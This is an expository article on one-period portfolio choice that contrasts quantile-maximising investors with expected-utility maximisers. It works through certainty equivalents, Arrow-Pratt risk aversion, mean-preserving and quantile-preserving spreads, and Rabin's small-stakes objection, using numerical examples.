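# Quantile Preferences and Expected Utility in One-Period Portfolio Choice

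## The one-period problem and the two ways of ranking portfolios

Portfolio choice is the problem of dividing money among assets whose future values are uncertain. Each division gives the investor a different gamble over final wealth, so the investor needs a way to rank gambles. Economists usually rank them by expected utility. The investor assigns a number, called utility, to each possible level of wealth, averages these numbers weighted by the probability of each level, and chooses the portfolio with the highest average. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a version of this in 1738. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms about rational preference in 1944, and it has been the standard model of choice under risk ever since.

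A newer rule ranks portfolios by one point in the distribution of final wealth, such as the 10th percentile or the median, instead of by an average. The investor picks the point and takes the portfolio with the highest wealth there. Such a point is called a quantile (the 10th percentile is the 0.1-quantile), and an investor who chooses this way is a quantile maximiser. Both kinds of investor accept the same probabilities and prefer more money to less, but they differ over which features of the distribution should count.

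### From weights to final wealth

An investor begins with wealth W₀ and can spread it over n assets. Each unit of money in asset i becomes R_i units by the end of the period. R_i is the asset's gross return: 1.10 means a gain of 10 per cent, and unless the asset is safe, R_i is random. The investor chooses the weights w_1, …, w_n, the fractions of wealth that go into each asset, which sum to one. Final wealth is

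W = W₀ × (w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + … + w_n R_n).

De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022), in *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Decision Models*, use this set-up and also forbid short sales (selling borrowed assets), so every weight lies between 0 and 1. They maximise a quantile of the portfolio's return, whereas the formula above uses wealth. A quantile maximiser chooses the same portfolio either way, because final wealth is the gross return multiplied by W₀, so the portfolio with the highest return at a given quantile also has the highest wealth there. For an expected-utility maximiser the difference can matter, because, depending on the utility function, a 20 per cent loss can weigh differently on someone who starts with 100 and someone who starts with a million.

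The investor makes a single decision, at the start. This is a substantive restriction for a quantile maximiser. Suppose an investor who cares about the 0.3-quantile of final wealth plans two rounds of trading. The plan can go badly wrong in events with a total probability just under 0.3 without lowering that quantile. If one of those events happens and the investor then maximises the 0.3-quantile from that point on, there may be good reason to abandon the plan. An expected-utility maximiser doesn't have this problem, because averaging the conditional averages gives the overall average. Quantiles don't have this property, a difference Manski noted in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986) when discussing compound lotteries.

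*Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2020) studies this problem for an investor who can trade continuously up to a fixed date. It looks for strategies that the investor would never want to abandon along the way, among those in which the amount in risky assets is a constant plus a multiple of current wealth. For quantiles below the median, the only such strategy holds no risky assets, and for quantiles above the median no such strategy exists. At the median, the investor sets a floor on wealth and puts anything above it into the portfolio with the fastest long-run growth. The problem does not arise in a single period, so one-period results about quantile maximisers should not be applied to someone who can revise the portfolio later.

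### Quantile, expected utility and certainty equivalent

Both rules start from the cumulative distribution of final wealth, F(x), the probability that W ends at or below x. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the τ-quantile is

Q_τ(W) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ τ.

A quantile maximiser fixes τ and chooses the weights that maximise Q_τ(W). An expected-utility maximiser fixes an increasing function u and chooses the weights that maximise E[u(W)], the probability-weighted average of u(W). *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (2025) gets from the second rule to the first by replacing the expectation with the quantile, so that the investor compares portfolios by Q_τ[u(W)].

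The quantile rule ranks portfolios the same way for every continuous, strictly increasing utility function u. Such a function keeps outcomes in the same order, so the τ-quantile of u(W) is u applied to the τ-quantile of W, and the portfolio with the higher u(Q_τ(W)) is the one with the higher Q_τ(W). The same argument doesn't work for an average, because the mean of u(W) generally differs from u of the mean.

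E[u(W)] is measured in units of utility, which are hard to interpret. The certainty equivalent converts it into money. It is the sure amount c that the investor finds exactly as good as the risky W, so u(c) = E[u(W)] for an expected-utility maximiser. For a quantile maximiser, the certainty equivalent of W is Q_τ(W) itself, because every quantile of a sure amount is that amount.

### Three outcomes against a sure 102

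An investor has 100 to invest and, for now, must choose one of two portfolios without mixing them. The safe portfolio is worth 102 at the end of the period. The risky one is worth 80, 110 or 130, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so its mean is 110.

Suppose first that the investor maximises expected utility with u equal to the natural logarithm, a common choice in finance. The expected utility of the risky portfolio is

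0.2 ln 80 + 0.5 ln 110 + 0.3 ln 130 ≈ 0.876 + 2.350 + 1.460 ≈ 4.687,

and the amount whose logarithm is 4.687 is about 108.5. That is well above 102, and the log investor takes the risk.

The quantiles come from the cumulative distribution of wealth, which is 0 below 80, 0.2 from 80 up to 110, 0.7 from 110 up to 130, and 1 from 130 onward. The 0.1-quantile is 80, the lowest wealth level at which the cumulative distribution is at least 0.1. The 0.3-quantile is 110.

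| Investor | Certainty equivalent of the risky portfolio | Choice against a sure 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Log utility | about 108.5 | risky |
| Quantile maximiser, τ = 0.1 | 80 | safe |
| Quantile maximiser, τ = 0.3 | 110 | risky |

The log investor and the τ = 0.3 investor agree here, but for different reasons. If the safe option paid 109, the log investor would switch to it, while the τ = 0.3 investor would stay with the gamble. Every τ above 0.2 and up to 0.7 gives the same certainty equivalent of 110, because the cumulative distribution jumps from 0.2 to 0.7 at that value. The probability of finishing at or below the τ-quantile can therefore exceed τ. For example, 110 is the 0.3-quantile, but the chance of finishing at 110 or less is 0.7.

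Flat stretches of the curve cause a different problem. Between 80 and 110 the curve sits at exactly 0.2, so any level in that range could be called the 0.2-quantile. Manski takes the smallest, as do de Castro and colleagues and Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*. Xu (2014), in *A Note on the Quantile Formulation*, takes the upper end, as do He and colleagues. An investor with τ = 0.2 values the portfolio at 80 and declines it under the first convention, but values it at 110 and accepts it under the second. The conventions disagree only when the curve is flat at exactly height τ. This can happen when wealth has a handful of discrete outcomes, but not when it has a continuous distribution without gaps. Below, Q_τ(W) always means the lower value.

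At τ = 0 the investor looks only at the worst possible outcome, and at τ = 1 only at the best. Rostek shows that these are the maxmin and maxmax rules of decision theory. A maxmin investor ignores probabilities except to determine which outcomes are possible. When τ is strictly between 0 and 1, the size of the probabilities matters too.

### One integral, two sets of weights

The two rules look like different kinds of object, an average and a position in a ranking. A change of variable puts them in the same form. Draw a number p at random, uniformly between 0 and 1, and look up Q_p(W). The result has the same distribution as W: in the example, a fifth of the draws give 80, half give 110 and the rest give 130. So the expected utility of W equals the average of u(Q_p(W)) over all p,

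E[u(W)] = ∫₀¹ u(Q_p(W)) dp.

Bassett, Koenker and Kordas (2004), in *Pessimistic Portfolio Allocation and Choquet Expected Utility*, describe this as cutting the distribution into "equally likely" slices, ordered from worst to best. An expected-utility maximiser gives every slice the same weight. They then let the weights vary by replacing dp with another probability measure dν(p) on the interval from 0 to 1. If all the weight is on the single point p = τ, the integral reduces to u(Q_τ(W)), and the investor is a quantile maximiser.

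If the bad outcome is 8 instead of 80 and the probabilities stay the same, every quantile up to 0.2 falls. The certainty equivalent drops from 108.5 to about 68.5 for the log investor, who now prefers the sure 102. The 0.3-quantile is still 110, so the τ = 0.3 investor still takes the risk. As long as the bad outcome is below 110 and has a probability under 0.3, its size doesn't affect that investor's choice.

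Of the many rules in between, Bassett and colleagues give particular attention to one that spreads its weight evenly over the worst slices, from 0 up to α, and gives none to the rest. With u(x) = x and α = 0.3, this is the average of the worst 30 per cent of outcomes. For the gamble in the original example, it is (0.2 × 80 + 0.1 × 110) / 0.3 = 90, so an investor using this rule would take the sure 102. The 0.3-quantile maximiser takes the gamble, because that investor ranks portfolios by the best outcome in the worst 30 per cent rather than by the average. The two investors are easy to confuse because both describe their concern as the bottom 30 per cent.

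Xu also uses the weighted integral to solve a portfolio problem in which the investor distorts the probabilities. Xu chooses the whole curve of quantiles directly, and the objective reduces to ordinary expected utility when there is no distortion. Nguyen (2026), in *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, applies the integral to committees whose members each care about a different quantile. The group can put weight on several members' quantiles at once, and a single quantile and the plain mean are special cases.

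### Where the quantile rule came from

In a 1986 working paper, published as a journal article in 1988, Manski proposed quantile maximisation as a model of rational choice under uncertainty. He wrote that the model "appears not to have been proposed previously". That claim has held up within decision theory. Rostek, who later derived the rule from axioms, credits Manski as the first to examine the risk preferences of quantile maximisers.

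Before Manski, Geoffrion's *Stochastic Programming with Aspiration or Fractile Criteria* (1967) gave an algorithm for maximising a fixed fractile, or quantile, of an uncertain payoff when the quantile level is below one half and the coefficients are normally distributed. The algorithm was meant for solving planning problems, whereas Manski asked what preferences a person who used such an objective would have.

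Quantiles entered finance through regulation. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission revised its capital requirements for securities firms, aiming to cover, with 95 per cent confidence, the losses a troubled firm might suffer in the 30 days the commission assumed it would take to liquidate. Holton (2002), in *History of Value-at-Risk*, counts this as a rudimentary form of value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds with only a stated small probability. By 1986 Kenneth Garbade of Bankers Trust was calculating the 0.99-quantile of loss for bond portfolios. The earliest printed example of the name that Holton gives dates from July 1993, and JP Morgan made the measure widely known with its free RiskMetrics service in October 1994.

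Value at risk is a low quantile of wealth with the sign changed. Measured from the starting 100, the risky portfolio in the example has a value at risk of 100 − 80 = 20 at the 10 per cent level, and the safe one has a value at risk of −2, which means a sure gain of 2. With initial wealth fixed, the 0.1-quantile maximiser therefore wants the smallest 10 per cent value at risk. Banks and regulators seldom aim to minimise value at risk. De Castro and colleagues point out that in portfolio problems it normally serves as a constraint, limiting losses while the investor maximises something else.

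One reason to maximise a quantile is that many people can describe what they want from their savings as a floor. Parents who know what a child's tuition will cost and when it is due can say how much they need and what chance of falling short they would accept, but few could state a coefficient of risk aversion. Das, Markowitz and colleagues (2010) build on this way of thinking in *Portfolio Optimization with Mental Accounts*, where the investor keeps a separate mental account for each goal and risk is the probability of failing to reach that account's threshold. An investor can fix the threshold and minimise the chance of missing it, as in some of the older "safety-first" rules, or fix the chance and maximise the threshold. A quantile maximiser does the second. If Q_τ(W) = L, wealth reaches L with probability at least 1 − τ, so an investor with τ = 0.1 wants the highest floor that wealth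 will reach with at least 90% probability.

A floor is also easy to delegate. De Castro and colleagues observe that a portfolio manager working for a quantile maximiser needs to know only the client's τ, not the utility function. But the choice of portfolio then depends heavily on that one number. In the example, a client who reports a τ of 0.19 gets the safe portfolio and one who reports 0.21 gets the risky one, and few clients are likely to know their own tolerance to within two percentage points.

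## How the curvature of utility expresses attitude to risk

A single number, τ, describes a quantile maximiser's attitude to risk, but describing an expected-utility maximiser's attitude takes a whole utility curve. In the earlier example, the log investor valued a portfolio with a mean of 110 at only about 108.5. The difference of about 1.5 comes entirely from the curvature of the logarithm, because an investor with the straight-line utility u(x) = x would value every gamble at its mean.

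### Why a bend makes the sure mean better

Suppose an investor with log utility and wealth of 100 considers an even bet of 20, which leaves 80 or 120 with equal probability. Winning would raise utility by ln 120 − ln 100 ≈ 0.182, and losing would lower it by ln 100 − ln 80 ≈ 0.223. The possible loss of utility is larger than the possible gain, so the investor would rather keep the 100. The same is true for any concave utility function, meaning one whose slope falls as wealth rises, because each unit of money above 100 adds less utility than each unit below 100.

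On a graph of the utility function, the straight line between the points at 80 and 120 lies below the curve. The expected utility of the bet is the height of this line at its midpoint, and the utility of a sure 100 is the height of the curve directly above. If the probabilities are unequal, the expected utility is the height of the line at a point nearer the likelier outcome, which is still below the curve. The argument therefore covers every gamble with two outcomes.

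For more outcomes, use a tangent. Let m be the mean of W, and draw the line that touches the curve at m. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, so

u(W) ≤ u(m) + u′(m)(W − m)

whatever W turns out to be. Now average both sides. The deviation W − m averages to zero, which leaves E[u(W)] ≤ u(m). This is Jensen's inequality. It means that the certainty equivalent is at most the mean, so the risk premium (the mean minus the certainty equivalent) is never negative.

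A convex utility function, one that bends upwards, reverses the inequality and describes someone who seeks risk. Many people insure their houses and also buy lottery tickets. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage suggested in 1948 that such people have a concave utility function with a convex section. Kenneth Arrow disliked this idea, as Yaari recounts in *Kenneth J. Arrow's Work on Coping with Risk and Uncertainty*, and suspected that gamblers exaggerate very small probabilities. Portfolio theory mostly follows Arrow and keeps u concave throughout.

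### What the investor would pay to avoid a small risk

The size of the premium depends on how sharply u curves. The standard formula comes from Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, published in 1964 and reprinted in a 1992 collection. Arrow independently developed similar ideas and published his version in 1965.

Write final wealth as m + z, where z has mean zero and a small variance σ². The risk premium π is the amount that makes the investor indifferent between bearing z and giving up π for certain:

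u(m − π) = E[u(m + z)].

Since π is small, the left side is approximately u(m) − πu′(m). On the right, the expansion must go one step further, because the first-order term averages to zero. That gives u(m) + ½σ²u″(m). Setting the two equal and solving for π gives

π ≈ ½ × A(m) × σ², where A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

A(x) is the Arrow-Pratt measure of absolute risk aversion at wealth x. For log utility, u′ is 1/x and u″ is −1/x², so A(x) = 1/x, which is 0.01 at a wealth of 100. The even bet of 20 has a variance of 400, and the formula gives a premium of 2.00. The exact certainty equivalent is the square root of 80 × 120, or 97.98, so the true premium is 2.02.

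| Even bet, log investor with 100 | Exact premium | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 80 | 40.00 | 32.00 |

The risk premium is roughly proportional to the variance, so it is about a hundred times smaller for a bet ten times smaller. An expected-utility maximiser with a smooth u is therefore almost indifferent to small fair bets, which is discussed below as an objection. Someone with 120 who faces an even chance of losing 40 would pay 22.02 for full insurance, about 10 per cent above the fair price of 20. The markup is 1 per cent for the small bet and 50 per cent for the large one. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, call this willingness to pay a higher percentage markup on larger risks "size-of-risk aversion".

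The approximation uses only the variance, so it is inaccurate when a gamble has one very bad outcome. If the bad outcome of the earlier three-outcome portfolio is 8 instead of 80, the mean is 95.6 and the log investor's premium is about 27, but the approximation gives about 10.

### How the premium changes as wealth grows

Absolute risk aversion, A(x), concerns bets of a fixed amount of money. For bets of a fixed percentage of wealth, the measure is relative risk aversion, R(x) = x × A(x). For log utility, it equals 1 at every wealth level.

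If absolute risk aversion is constant at some a > 0, the utility function must be −e^(−ax), up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. With a = 0.01, the investor would pay 1.99 to avoid the even bet of 20, whether their wealth is 100 or a million. Few people would behave like that. The log investor would pay 2.02 at a wealth of 100 but only 0.20 at 1,000, because their absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises. Pratt thought this pattern was more sensible.

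Constant relative risk aversion at a level γ gives u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(x) = log x when γ = 1. An investor with this utility would give up the same share of wealth to avoid a given percentage risk, whatever their wealth. For a log investor facing an even chance of gaining or losing 20 per cent, that share is 2.02 per cent. In the power case, u(W₀R) is u(R) multiplied by a positive constant, and in the log case it is u(R) plus a constant. Initial wealth therefore does not affect the portfolio weights, and the investor chooses the same portfolio whether they apply u to returns or to final wealth.

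Arrow hypothesized that absolute risk aversion falls with wealth and relative risk aversion rises. A richer investor would then put more money into the risky asset but a smaller fraction of their wealth. As Yaari points out, this hypothesis rules out quadratic utility, which economists had used to justify ranking portfolios by mean and variance alone. With u(x) = x − 0.002x², for example, absolute risk aversion rises from 0.0067 at a wealth of 100 to 0.02 at 200. The investor would pay about 1.3 to avoid the bet of 20 at the lower wealth and 3.9 at the higher one. Above a wealth of 250, the investor would prefer less money to more. Ranking by mean and variance can still be justified without quadratic utility, but only by restricting the distributions of returns.

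### Which changes every risk averter dislikes

Jensen's inequality compares a gamble with its sure mean, but investors usually compare one gamble with another. In *Increasing Risk* (1970), Rothschild and Stiglitz asked when one of two gambles with the same mean is clearly riskier. They based their answer on the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution out to both sides without changing the mean.

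Replacing the 120 in the even bet between 80 and 120 with a further even bet between 100 and 140 keeps the mean at 100 but lowers the log investor's certainty equivalent from 97.98 to 97.29. This follows from Jensen's inequality again, applied to one branch of the gamble. Anyone with a concave u weakly prefers a sure 120 to an even chance of 100 or 140, and the other branch is unchanged. In general, adding noise that averages zero after every outcome never raises expected utility when u is concave.

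Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that the connection also runs the other way. For gambles X and Y on a bounded range of outcomes, the following statements are equivalent:

- every investor with a concave u likes X at least as much as Y;
- Y has the same distribution as X plus noise whose mean is zero given any value of X;
- X and Y have the same mean, and for every target y the average shortfall below y is at least as large under Y as under X.

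The shortfall is y − W when wealth W is below the target y, and zero otherwise. Rothschild and Stiglitz state this condition equivalently using areas under the cumulative distributions. Whenever these conditions hold, a sequence of mean-preserving spreads leads from X to Y, exactly or in the limit. One of Rothschild and Stiglitz's lemmas on constructing the sequence contained an error, which Leshno, Levy and Spector corrected in a 1997 comment, *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, without changing the conclusions. In *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, Abe (2024) gives a simpler construction for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

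The theorem leaves many pairs of gambles unranked. Consider a "crash" portfolio that pays 110 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, and a "jackpot" portfolio that pays 80 with probability 0.8 and 180 with probability 0.2. Both have a mean of 100, but the standard deviation is 30 for the crash portfolio and 40 for the jackpot. The log investor prefers the jackpot despite its higher variance, valuing it at about 94.1 and the crash portfolio at about 86.5. The quadratic investor from the previous example prefers the crash portfolio, because quadratic utility ranks gambles with equal means by variance.

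The shortfalls explain the disagreement. Against a target of 80, the crash portfolio falls short by 7 on average and the jackpot never does. Against a target of 110, the crash portfolio falls short by 10 on average and the jackpot by 24. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that whenever the comparison reverses like this, some risk averters prefer one gamble and some prefer the other. They took this as a reason to prefer their definition of risk to variance, which always ranks one of two gambles as riskier when their means are equal and their variances differ.

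### What can and cannot change in u

Suppose an investor replaces u with 5 + 3u. Every expected utility becomes 5 plus three times its old value, so the ranking of portfolios and every certainty equivalent stay the same. In general, adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive constant has no effect on choice. The second derivative u″ cannot measure risk aversion by itself, because tripling u triples u″ without changing any choice. A(x) divides u″ by u′, which also triples, so the ratio is unchanged. A(x) contains everything about u that matters for choice. Integrating it recovers the logarithm of u′, and integrating u′ recovers u, up to an added constant and a positive multiple that do not affect choice.

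Bending u is another matter. The functions x, ln x and −1/x all increase with wealth, so they agree on every choice between sure amounts. Offer the even gamble between 80 and 120 against a sure 97, and they part. The certainty equivalents are 100, 97.98 and 96, which means that the first two investors gamble and the one with −1/x takes the 97. (A quantile maximiser's choice would survive the bending.)

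Utility in this theory is therefore cardinal, meaning that the relative sizes of differences in utility are meaningful. Choices reveal these relative sizes. The log investor, for example, is indifferent between keeping 100 and taking a gamble that pays 120 with a probability of about 0.55 and 80 otherwise. That probability is the rise in utility from 80 to 100 as a fraction of the rise from 80 to 120. Utility summarizes how a person chooses among gambles and need not measure pleasure. *Bounding risk aversion* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2026) shows how to bound absolute and relative risk aversion from a finite number of observed choices, without assuming a functional form for u.

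### When one investor is more risk averse than another

Suppose Ann and Bob both maximise expected utility. By Pratt's theorem, as presented in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion* (Crawford 1991), Ann's absolute risk aversion is at least as high as Bob's at every wealth level if and only if her certainty equivalent is no higher than his for every gamble. Each condition is also equivalent to Ann's utility function being a concave transformation of Bob's, u_Ann = φ(u_Bob), with φ increasing and concave.

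Jensen's inequality supplies the main step. If c_Ann and c_Bob are the two certainty equivalents of W, then

u_Ann(c_Ann) = E[φ(u_Bob(W))] ≤ φ(E[u_Bob(W)]) = φ(u_Bob(c_Bob)) = u_Ann(c_Bob),

and so c_Ann ≤ c_Bob.

The theorem's condition is strong because the inequality must hold at every wealth level. Suppose Ann has log utility and Bob has constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01. Ann's measure falls from 0.02 at a wealth of 50 to 0.005 at 200, crossing Bob's at 100. To avoid the even bet of 20, Ann would pay 4.17 at a wealth of 50 and 1.00 at 200, while Bob would pay 1.99 at either level. Neither is more risk averse overall, and a single score for each of them would hide this.

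A second complication is that the investor may have other risks that the portfolio cannot remove, such as an uncertain salary. Even if Ann is more risk averse than Bob at every level of wealth, she may then pay less than he would to eliminate a given risk. Romer, Kihlstrom and Williams (1981), in *Risk Aversion with Random Initial Wealth*, show that the ranking still holds if the two risks are independent and at least one of the investors has absolute risk aversion that does not increase with wealth. An investor with no safe asset available must choose between risky positions. Ross (1981), in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large*, argues that the Arrow-Pratt ordering is generally too weak for such choices and proposes a more demanding one.

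### Rabin's objection

Many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, though an investor with log utility accepts it whenever wealth exceeds $1,100. In 2000 Matthew Rabin argued that no plausible concave u can explain such refusals. *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory* (Harrison, Lau and colleagues, 2017) cites one of his examples: an expected-utility maximiser who turns down this bet at every wealth level between $100 and $300,000 must also, with $290,000, turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or gaining $12 million.

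The argument needs only concavity. Refusing the small bet at wealth w means that the next $110 adds no more utility than the last $100 did:

u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).

Because the slope of u falls, the left side is at least 110u′(w + 110) and the right side is at most 100u′(w − 100). So over $210, marginal utility falls to at most 10/11 of what it was. If the person refuses the bet at every wealth level, the decline compounds, and after $21,000 an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth as much as at the start. The total utility of all possible gains is therefore finite. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, work out the sum and find that someone who refuses the small bet at all wealth levels above $100 must refuse any even bet with a possible loss of $1,680, however large the prize. In Arrow-Pratt terms, a decline of 1/11 per $210 means an average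 absolute risk aversion of about 0.00045. At a wealth of $290,000, that implies a relative risk aversion of about 130, compared with 1 for the log investor.

Cox and Sadiraj accept this calculation but dispute Rabin and Richard Thaler's conclusion that expected utility theory is implausible. The axioms don't require u to apply to final wealth. If u applies to income, meaning the gain or loss itself, then refusing the bet at every wealth level reflects the same preference each time, and it doesn't imply a compounding decline in marginal utility. Cox and Sadiraj give a utility function for income under which a person requires a possible gain of about $149 to accept an even chance of losing $100. For a possible loss of $1,680, the required gain is about $3,411, which is cautious but not absurd.

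This reply saves the theory but weakens the model of portfolio choice. While initial wealth is fixed, a utility function for income is also a function of final wealth, so everything about concavity and spreads still holds. But the income model no longer links an investor's choices at different levels of initial wealth, so it cannot explain why a richer investor should take more risk. Cox and Sadiraj therefore also propose a utility function that takes initial wealth and income as two separate arguments.

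Harrison and colleagues instead dispute Rabin's premise that the same person would refuse small bets over a wide range of wealth. Earlier experiments had shown only that people with different amounts of wealth refuse such bets. The researchers gave 590 students at Georgia State University 28 choices each and varied the money at stake in the laboratory. A student might choose between a sure $15 and an even chance of $7 or $25, and elsewhere between a sure $135 and an even chance of $127 or $145. In both choices, the bet offers a gain of $10 or a loss of $8 relative to the sure amount. The estimated probability of a safe choice was 0.68 when the sure amount was $15 and 0.33 when it was $135.

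That is good evidence against a fixed aversion to small bets, at least among these students, but weaker evidence for utility of final wealth. An extra $120 changes a student's total wealth very little, so with a smooth u over total wealth, their choices would hardly change. The students may well have judged the laboratory money separately from everything else they owned, as the income model assumes.

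Rabin and Thaler favoured theories with loss aversion, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Cox and Sadiraj answer that a similar calibration, built from bets with only positive payoffs, creates the same kind of problem for every theory with a concave function of money, including the main one with loss aversion. Sadiraj argues in *Probabilistic Risk Attitudes and Local Risk Aversion* that moving the caution from money to probabilities doesn't avoid the problem either, because the probability distortions needed to explain why people refuse small bets produce paradoxes of their own. For a quantile maximiser with τ at or below one half, Rabin's absurd conclusion follows without any calibration. The relevant quantile of an even bet is its worse outcome, so this investor refuses to risk $100 on such a bet, however large the prize.

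## How the chosen quantile expresses attitude to risk

The investor who won't risk $100 on an even bet, however large the prize, would still refuse with any other increasing utility function, even a convex one. A quantile maximiser's caution comes from τ alone, which de Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences*, present as a simplification. But relying on τ alone has some odd results. An investor with a fairly low τ turns down even bets with excellent payoffs, yet accepts a fair gamble with a rare and ruinous loss.

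### Why the bend in u drops out

Let u be continuous and strictly increasing, and write q for Q_τ(W). The claim is that Q_τ(u(W)) = u(q).

Since u is strictly increasing, u(W) ≤ u(q) exactly when W ≤ q. This has probability F(q), which is at least τ, so the τ-quantile of u(W) is at most u(q).

The τ-quantile of u(W) is also no lower than u(q), because for every utility level y below u(q), the probability that u(W) ≤ y is less than τ. If u never falls as low as y, that probability is zero. Otherwise, because u is continuous, some wealth level x below q has u(x) = y, and the probability is F(x). This is less than τ because q is the smallest wealth level at which F reaches τ. The τ-quantile of u(W) is therefore u(q).

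The proof requires the utility function u to be continuous. Suppose u equals wealth below 100 and wealth plus 50 from 100 upwards, and compare a sure 100 with a gamble spread uniformly between 0 and 200. Both have a median wealth of 100. The sure amount has a utility of 150, but the gamble has a median utility of 100, because half of its probability lies below the jump. Manski states the result for every strictly increasing function, which is slightly too broad. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (Liu, de Castro and Galvao, 2026) gives a version that allows jumps as long as u takes the lower value at the jump.

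De Castro and colleagues point out that replacing a concave u with a convex one therefore changes no quantile choice. For example, an investor may choose between a sure 109 and the earlier gamble, which pays 80, 110 or 130 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An expected-utility maximiser with log utility values the gamble at 108.5 and takes the sure amount. With the convex u(x) = x², the value rises to about 111.4 and the investor gambles. A quantile maximiser with τ = 0.3 compares ln 110 with ln 109 under log utility and 110² with 109² under the convex function, and gambles in both cases.

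The curvature of u matters when a person consumes at several dates. In the model in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2025), u determines how willingly people shift consumption over time, and τ determines their attitude to risk. An investor who cares only about wealth on one final date has no consumption to shift, so the curvature of u doesn't affect their choices.

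### Lower τ, lower certainty equivalent

The certainty equivalent of W is Q_τ(W). As τ falls, Q_τ(W) falls or stays the same, so the risk premium, which is the mean minus Q_τ(W), rises or stays the same. For the gamble above, whose mean is 110, the premium is 30 at τ = 0.1, zero at τ = 0.3 and −20 at τ = 0.8. A negative premium means that the investor would demand more than the mean to give up the gamble.

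In the simplest sense, a lower τ means more caution. If an investor prefers a sure amount c to a gamble, then c is above the gamble's τ-quantile. It is then also above every lower quantile, so everyone with a lower τ also prefers c. An investor with a higher τ may prefer the gamble. Suppose the choice is between a sure 50 and a gamble that pays nothing with probability 0.3 and 100 otherwise. An investor with τ = 0.2 values the gamble at 0 and takes the 50, while one with τ = 0.4 values it at 100 and gambles.

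### Single crossing

Investors usually have to choose between two risky portfolios, and for that they need a definition of "riskier". Manski's definition uses only the cumulative distributions. Portfolio B is riskier than portfolio A if there is a wealth level s such that

F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t) for every t below s, and F_A(t) ≥ F_B(t) for every t from s upwards.

B is at least as likely as A to leave the investor at or below any given level under s, and at least as likely to leave the investor above any given level over s. This definition doesn't require the two gambles to have equal means, whereas Rothschild and Stiglitz's does.

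Let A be the gamble on 80, 110 and 130, and let B pay 70, 100 or 160 with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. B has the higher mean, 115 against 110, and is also riskier in Manski's sense, with the crossing at s = 110.

| Level τ | Quantile of A | Quantile of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | 80 | 70 | A |
| above 0.2, up to 0.3 | 110 | 70 | A |
| above 0.3, up to 0.6 | 110 | 100 | A |
| above 0.6, up to 0.7 | 110 | 160 | B |
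| above 0.7 | 130 | 160 | B |

The choice switches once, at τ = F_B(s) = 0.6. Manski's Proposition 3 shows that, for every pair that crosses once, investors with τ ≤ F_B(s) like A at least as much as B, and investors with a higher τ like B at least as much as A.

To prove this, suppose first that τ ≤ F_B(s), so Q_τ(B) ≤ s. At any wealth level t below Q_τ(B), we have F_A(t) ≤ F_B(t) < τ, so Q_τ(A) ≥ Q_τ(B). Now suppose that τ > F_B(s), so Q_τ(B) > s. At t = Q_τ(B), we have F_A(t) ≥ F_B(t) ≥ τ, so Q_τ(A) ≤ Q_τ(B).

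The rule does not apply when the curves cross more than once. The "crash" portfolio from the previous section pays 110 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise, and the "jackpot" pays 80 with probability 0.8 and 180 otherwise. Their curves cross twice, so investors with τ up to 0.1 choose the jackpot, those between 0.1 and 0.8 choose the crash portfolio, and those above 0.8 choose the jackpot again. Neither portfolio is riskier in Manski's sense, and raising τ does not consistently favor either one.

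### Spreads that preserve a quantile

Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that their riskier gamble equals the safer one plus noise that averages zero. Manski's counterpart is the minmax spread, which uses a fixed wealth level s, an outcome S drawn from the safer gamble A, and a second random amount E. If S is at or below s, the spread replaces it with the smaller of S and E, which can only lower it. If S is above s, the spread replaces it with the larger, which can only raise it. If the cumulative curves of A and B are equal at s, then B is riskier than A, with the crossing at s, exactly when some minmax spread at s turns A into B.

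For example, let S be 90 or 110 with equal probability, set s = 100, and let E be 60 or 150 with equal probability, independently of S. The result is 60, 90, 110 or 150, each with probability one quarter. Investors with τ up to 0.25 are worse off, those with τ above 0.75 are better off, and everyone in between is unaffected. The mean rises from 100 to 102.5, so this isn't a mean-preserving spread.

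Mendelson (1987), in *Quantile-preserving spread*, introduced a closely related idea. Y is a quantile-preserving spread of X if the two share a quantile q at the same level and Y has at least as much probability in both tails, meaning that F_Y ≥ F_X below q and F_Y ≤ F_X above it. Every gamble is a quantile-preserving spread of a sure amount equal to any one of its quantiles. For continuous distributions without gaps, the condition is the same as single crossing, but discrete gambles can cross without sharing a quantile, as A and B do in the table. Mendelson (1988), in *Testing quantile‐preserving spreads*, derived a statistical test for such spreads and used it to compare the dispersion of stock-index returns between months.

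The comparisons with sure amounts and the comparisons between gambles produce the same ranking of investors. De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020), in *Do People Maximize Quantiles?*, give an equivalence that, with one repair, reads as follows. For a Low investor with level τ′ and a High investor with level τ, these statements are equivalent:

- τ′ ≤ τ;
- whenever High prefers a sure amount to a gamble, so does Low;
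- whenever Y is a quantile-preserving spread of X and High strictly prefers X, Low likes X at least as much as Y;
- whenever Y is a quantile-preserving spread of X and Low strictly prefers Y, High likes Y at least as much as X.

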